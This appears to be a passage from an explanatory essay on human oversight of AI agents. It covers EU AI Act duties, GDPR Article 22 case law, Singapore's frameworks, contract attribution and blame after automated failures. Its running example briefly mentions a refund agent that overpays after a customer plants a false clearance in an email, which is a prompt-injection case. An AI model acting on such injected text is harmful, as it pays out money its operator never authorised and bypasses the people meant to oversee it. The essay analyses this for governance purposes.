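This position is most convincing in the cases the simple rule handles worst, where losses are too large to average and nobody can estimate the probabilities. The paper's example is a 1980 false alarm, in which US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The example supports keeping people involved, but it also shows that they need a separate source of information, because an approver who sees only the agent's own request has nothing to compare it with.

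The paper's limit on full autonomy still leaves builders to make most everyday choices about which steps need a person. The shop's agent falls below that limit because it can use only the tools its engineer provided, and a coding agent confined to a sandbox arguably does too.

The shop should rely mainly on boundaries. Code can pay ordinary claims under the cap and check emails for other customers' details. Exceptions should go to a worker, since the agent gets one in five wrong and each review is worth €6.40 (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × €80). Reviewing the 60 or so exceptions a day takes three hours. Any mention of smoke, fire or injury should go to a person immediately, whatever the reversibility class of the next step.

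The worker should also decide a small share of ordinary claims without the agent's help, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. Each of these decisions costs more than it saves, but the practice may help keep *d* at 0.8.

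## Legal duties and responsibility for automated steps

The law sometimes requires a person who can oversee an automated system, so a company can't always decide on human review by comparing costs. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements, which apply mainly to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan.

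The refund pipeline probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places customer-service agents that process refunds under the Act's transparency rules and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. Such an agent becomes high-risk if a company uses it in decisions about credit or insurance.

If the shop started selling sofas on instalments and had an agent assess which customers could afford to pay, that agent would be high-risk. Having a worker approve its assessments wouldn't change this, because the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The guidelines also treat an agentic system as a whole, so the shop probably couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the assessment among several small agents.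 The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes it as influential but not strictly binding.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, who use it. A shop that builds its own credit agent is both. The European Commission's online text includes *Article 12* on record-keeping, *Article 14* on human oversight and *Article 26* on deployers' duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the article that requires providers to keep logs.

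| Article | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer must assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

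Article 14 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

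Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but nothing in this list requires a person to approve every action. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". A worker who has 96 seconds for a case that takes three minutes arguably lacks that support, whatever their job description says. If the shop has reason to think the credit agent presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authorities.

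The duty to stay aware of automation bias looks weak given the evidence. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, professionals warned about a discriminatory model followed it as often as others followed a fair model. A provider could meet the wording of the duty with an on-screen warning that changes very little about how people decide.

### When the duties apply

None of these four articles applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit assessment and hiring, but standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for those uses and set it at 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

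The Act will apply to systems already on the market when the duties start only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the shop launched its credit agent in November 2027 and later replaced the underlying model, whether the Act applied would depend on whether the replacement counted as a significant design change. The rule also gives companies a reason to launch before the duties start.

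The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. They cover agents that interact with people, so they reach the refund agent too.

### What stays unclear for an agent with many small steps

The AI Act doesn't define "agent". In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission explains that the existing rules for AI systems and models cover agents, and calls its thinking on the subject "only preliminary". The Digital Omnibus does name "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the organisations that assess whether systems comply.

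Suppose the credit agent makes 40 tool calls before it recommends refusing a customer. Article 12 requires the log to cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but it doesn't specify whether each call counts or what an entry must contain. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, and these include the identity of the people who verified the result. A credit agent's log could therefore contain all 40 calls and leave out the worker who approved the refusal.

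*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log like this may satisfy part of the recording duty and still fail to support oversight. It treats Article 14 as the stronger basis for requiring more detailed records, since a record without the information needed to resolve the question at issue can't show that effective oversight was possible. That reading is sensible, though deployers may not expect to need more than the required logs.

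The overseer's task is also unclear. If the agent handles 100 applications a day at 40 calls each, a worker who spends ten seconds on every call needs about 11 hours a day. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that having a person check each action would comply with the wording of Article 14 but undermine its purpose. A worker who sees only the final recommendation can override it but may not learn that the agent looked up the wrong person at call 12.

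*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 14 assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that it is technically feasible to halt or reverse its actions. The objection is strongest for reversal, because a person can easily override a recommendation to refuse credit but cannot recall a sent email. Article 14 gives the provider some latitude, since it refers to reversing the system's "output" and only where appropriate. But if "output" means only the text on the screen, the power to reverse it is of little use when the system's purpose is to act.

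Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This would be more useful to the shop than debating whether its software is really an agent, because the inventory would immediately show that one tool makes payments and another can send a customer's details to a stranger.

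### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

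The article doesn't distinguish models from fixed rules. The shop's 30-day rule is automated processing just as much as its agent is.

The word "solely" seems to offer an easy way out, which is to put a person at the end of the process. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), narrowed it considerably. A woman in Germany failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculated scores, but it kept the details secret and argued that its clients made the actual decisions. The court rejected that argument in four steps:

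1. "Decision" is a broad term, and can include the calculation of a score.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically.
3. According to the German court, a bank that received too low a score refused the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore played a determining role and affected the applicant significantly.
4. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had reached it.

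The score was therefore itself an automated decision, and Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies. The result depended on a factual finding about how often a low score led to a refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The same issue arises inside one company if a worker at the shop has approved the credit agent's last 2,000 recommendations without changing one. The fourth step matters less here, because the shop has access to both the agent and the worker and could explain the result itself. But the other three steps don't depend on having two companies. If customers are refused whenever the agent recommends it, a court could well treat the recommendation as the decision and the worker's approval as a formality.

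The approval rate alone wouldn't settle this, just as it didn't for the worker who approves 300 refunds a day. The shop would have a much stronger case if it could show that the worker catches planted errors, has the applicant's file open and is free to refuse. In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, the EU's data protection authorities similarly warn companies against fabricating human involvement and ask for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result.

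Courts have also examined what human review of automated decisions involved in practice. In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

A refused €60 refund is harder to challenge under Article 22 of the GDPR than a refusal of credit, because the effect on most customers is small. Refusing credit is a clear case, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the CJEU decided in February 2025, falls between the two. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The dispute was about the explanation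 she was owed, so the case is weak authority on how large an effect must be, but it shows that disputes involving small sums can reach court.

The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. One way to give that account is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This resembles the test for effective control, except that it varies the customer's facts instead of the decision-maker's judgement. The shop can do this easily for the 30-day rule ("four days earlier and we would have paid"). For a model, it would have to rerun the case with different facts, probably many times.

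A shop that uses a nominal approver pays for the worker's time and may still owe the customer everything that Article 22 requires for an automated decision. It would do better to give the worker a real chance to disagree, or to automate openly and offer a proper review to customers who object.

### Singapore's two documents

Singapore has mostly chosen guidance over binding rules for agents. Its regulator, IMDA, published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help end users act responsibly. Its advice to require approval at significant checkpoints is more concrete than the AI Act's general standard.

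The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting organised by Singapore in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. Its companion report lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under six of them, agents should have as few permissions as possible, a traceable identity and auditable actions, and people should be able to understand, interrupt and oversee them. The other four concern validation for deployment, resistance to attack, the stability of groups of agents and assurance while agents are running.

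| | EU AI Act | IMDA's framework | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Voluntary | None |
| Where people step in | Wherever the risks and the system's autonomy call for it | At significant checkpoints | Human oversight is one principle of ten |
| Who is responsible | Providers and deployers, with separate duties | Each organisation assigns responsibilities, inside and outside | Developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects share it |

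The ten principles don't include reversibility. The closest is interruptibility, but stopping an agent doesn't undo a payment it has already made. The omission is odd because the rest of the list is close to what one would conclude from the experiments and incidents of the past two years.

Bengio and colleagues state that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure, which is surely true of the technology. But contract law doesn't accept this as an answer to a customer who has lost money, and it would be useless to the customer.

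### Whose act is it when software makes the deal?

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. A model law is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. Under this one, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

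So when the agent pays €100 for a €60 lamp, the shop has paid €100. It can't defend itself by saying that the model, or the company that trained it, made the payment. Air Canada tried a similar defence in a Canadian small-claims case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, after its website's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

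The model law also bars the other party from relying on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. The customer who planted the false clearance in an email certainly knew. But the shop must still show that it couldn't reasonably have expected the payment. This gets harder every year, since an engineer who has read about prompt injection could have expected such a payment.

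US law deals with a different mistake. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's software. Suppose an American customer means to order one lamp and types 11. The customer can undo the order if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if the customer:

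- promptly tells the shop about the error
- takes reasonable steps to return the lamps, or follows the shop's reasonable instructions
- hasn't used the lamps or gained anything from them.

The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions, but it can avoid most such cases by asking the customer "11 lamps?" before it takes the money. This prompt has legal value even if some customers click through it, because the legal test is whether they had an opportunity to correct the error.

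The protection covers only individuals who make an error while dealing with someone else's software. If the shop's own agent overpays, no individual has made such an error, so the shop has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The position of a customer whose personal shopping agent orders 11 lamps is also uncertain, because the drafters finished the act in 1999 and were thinking of a person at a keyboard.

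### The moral crumple zone and the named human

Contract law attributes the act to the company and does not require a guilty employee, but managers, journalists and prosecutors often look for one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the result in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system, despite having had only limited control over what it did.

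One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, which much of the public account treated as the whole explanation. Elish argues that automation had shaped both the pilots' skills and the situation they faced, and that the blame didn't extend to its designers, but doesn't claim that the pilots were blameless.

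Both the human supervisor and the company can be at fault when an automated system causes harm. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for poor safety procedures and for failing to guard against the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, was the only party to face a criminal court.

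There is still a good case for naming a responsible person. When everyone shares responsibility, each can assume somebody else is checking, as the shop's engineer and its support manager did. A named person has a reason to ask awkward questions before launch and to press the stop button. Customers and investigators also know whom to ask. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires such a person, who must understand the system as well as answer for it.

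These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Elish objects to naming people as responsible for things they don't control. The support worker controls only a click on a screen that somebody else designed, while the manager controls the €100 cap, the number of cases per worker and whether the agent runs at all. If the shop wants to name someone as responsible for the payment process, it should name the manager. US market regulation already takes this approach. The rule that Knight Capital broke requires a broker's chief executive, not the technician who installs the code, to certify every year that the firm's risk controls comply.

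A fair test of responsibility is whether the named person could have refused to launch the system, or changed it, without losing their job. In most companies, the worker would not meet that test.

### Minab and the final human decision

The assurance that a human makes the final decision matters far more in war. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's November article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, the AI-enabled Maven system, made by the US company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

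Why the school was hit is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

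The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot establish whether software proposed the school as a target, failed to flag it or played no part in the error.

Even if Amodei's assurance is true, the school could still have been hit. If the file described the building from old images, an officer could have read every page, approved the strike in good conscience and been wrong, and no later step could have reversed it. The assurance covers only the authorisation of a strike, not who put the target on the list, how old the information was or whether the officer could learn of doubts raised elsewhere.

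An investigator also couldn't tell from the pace alone whether anyone had effective control. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked in parallel, and planners may have examined some targets long before the war. The investigator would need the file as the approver saw it, the dates of the images, any warnings and who received them, the time spent on review, and how often approvers turned a target down.

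Until those records are public, people can blame the wrong party. Blaming the officer who approved the strike could shield the people who set the pace and maintained the target list, and so could blaming "the AI" if the real failure was that someone ignored a warning.
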